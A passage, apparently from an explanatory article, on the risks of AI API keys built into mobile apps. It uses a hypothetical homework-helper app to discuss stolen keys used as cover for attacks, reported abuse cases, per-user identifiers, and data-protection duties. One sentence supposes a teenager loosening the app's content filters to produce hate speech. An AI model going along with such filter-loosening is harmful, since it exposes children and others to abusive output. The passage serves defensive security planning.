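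A limit on requests per minute can act sooner, because the provider can count requests as they arrive. The homework helper's developer could use a low limit to slow a thief and a spending cap to limit the total bill. Neither would do much to stop the resale trade, because resellers could switch to someone else's key.

### Who answers for harmful output

Harmful requests made with a stolen key at first appear to come from its owner. Anthropic calls this "cover" and lists it as one of three benefits of stealing AI credentials, along with the keys' resale value and free computing power.

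In one case, a politically motivated attacker used only stolen keys for a month to target European political parties, media and think-tanks. The attacker's requests were mixed in with the legitimate key owners' traffic, and the attacker broke into the systems of at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list. Separately, criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. These keys came from publicly available server software and companies' own systems, but a key taken from a phone app would have hidden the attackers' requests in the same way.

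A provider may have to suspend the account, which also disables the app's AI feature, before it knows who is responsible for the abuse. Investigators can later distinguish the account's owner from the thief, as they did in the Storm-2139 case. Microsoft said the group had broken its terms of use, and took legal action against the group's members rather than the customers whose keys they had used.

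The developer's position is probably weaker if the harmful requests come through the app itself. If a teenager loosens the homework helper's filters and produces hate speech, the developer can't blame a stolen key. The provider could reasonably hold the developer responsible for leaving the threshold where users could change it.

#### Identifiers for individual users

An identifier for each user can help the provider separate one person's abuse from everyone else's use. The homework helper's server would give each child's account a random code and attach it to every request from that account. If the provider reported abuse under one code, the developer could find and block that account. The code doesn't need to contain the child's name or email address.

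The server has to supply the identifier. If the app supplied it, the phone's owner could send a different identifier with each request and appear to be hundreds of people. The identifier, like the daily question count, works only if people can't keep creating new accounts.

Identifiers give less protection against a stolen key, because OpenAI doesn't require them and a thief can leave them out or make them up. The developer may still notice requests without identifiers, which can't have come through the homework helper's server.

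### Who answers for exposed data

Exposed data harms people who had no say in where the developer put the key. In one criminal operation that Anthropic describes, thieves took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. They posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. Anthropic doesn't say whether this breach began with a secret from an Android app.

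Evidence that AI keys in apps have been abused is more limited. One app's key exposed audio files, but CloudSEK didn't establish that anyone had stolen any of them.

The developer usually has the main legal responsibility for protecting users' data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must keep it secure. For the homework helper, that would be the developer, even if Google or OpenAI stored the files.

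Spending caps don't prevent this harm, because copying private files may cost very little. Revoking a stolen key may also come too late. In one intrusion, according to Anthropic, attackers who started with one stolen developer token gained full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The homework helper's developer can limit the possible damage beforehand by not giving the AI key access to children's files and by deleting conversations the app no longer needs.
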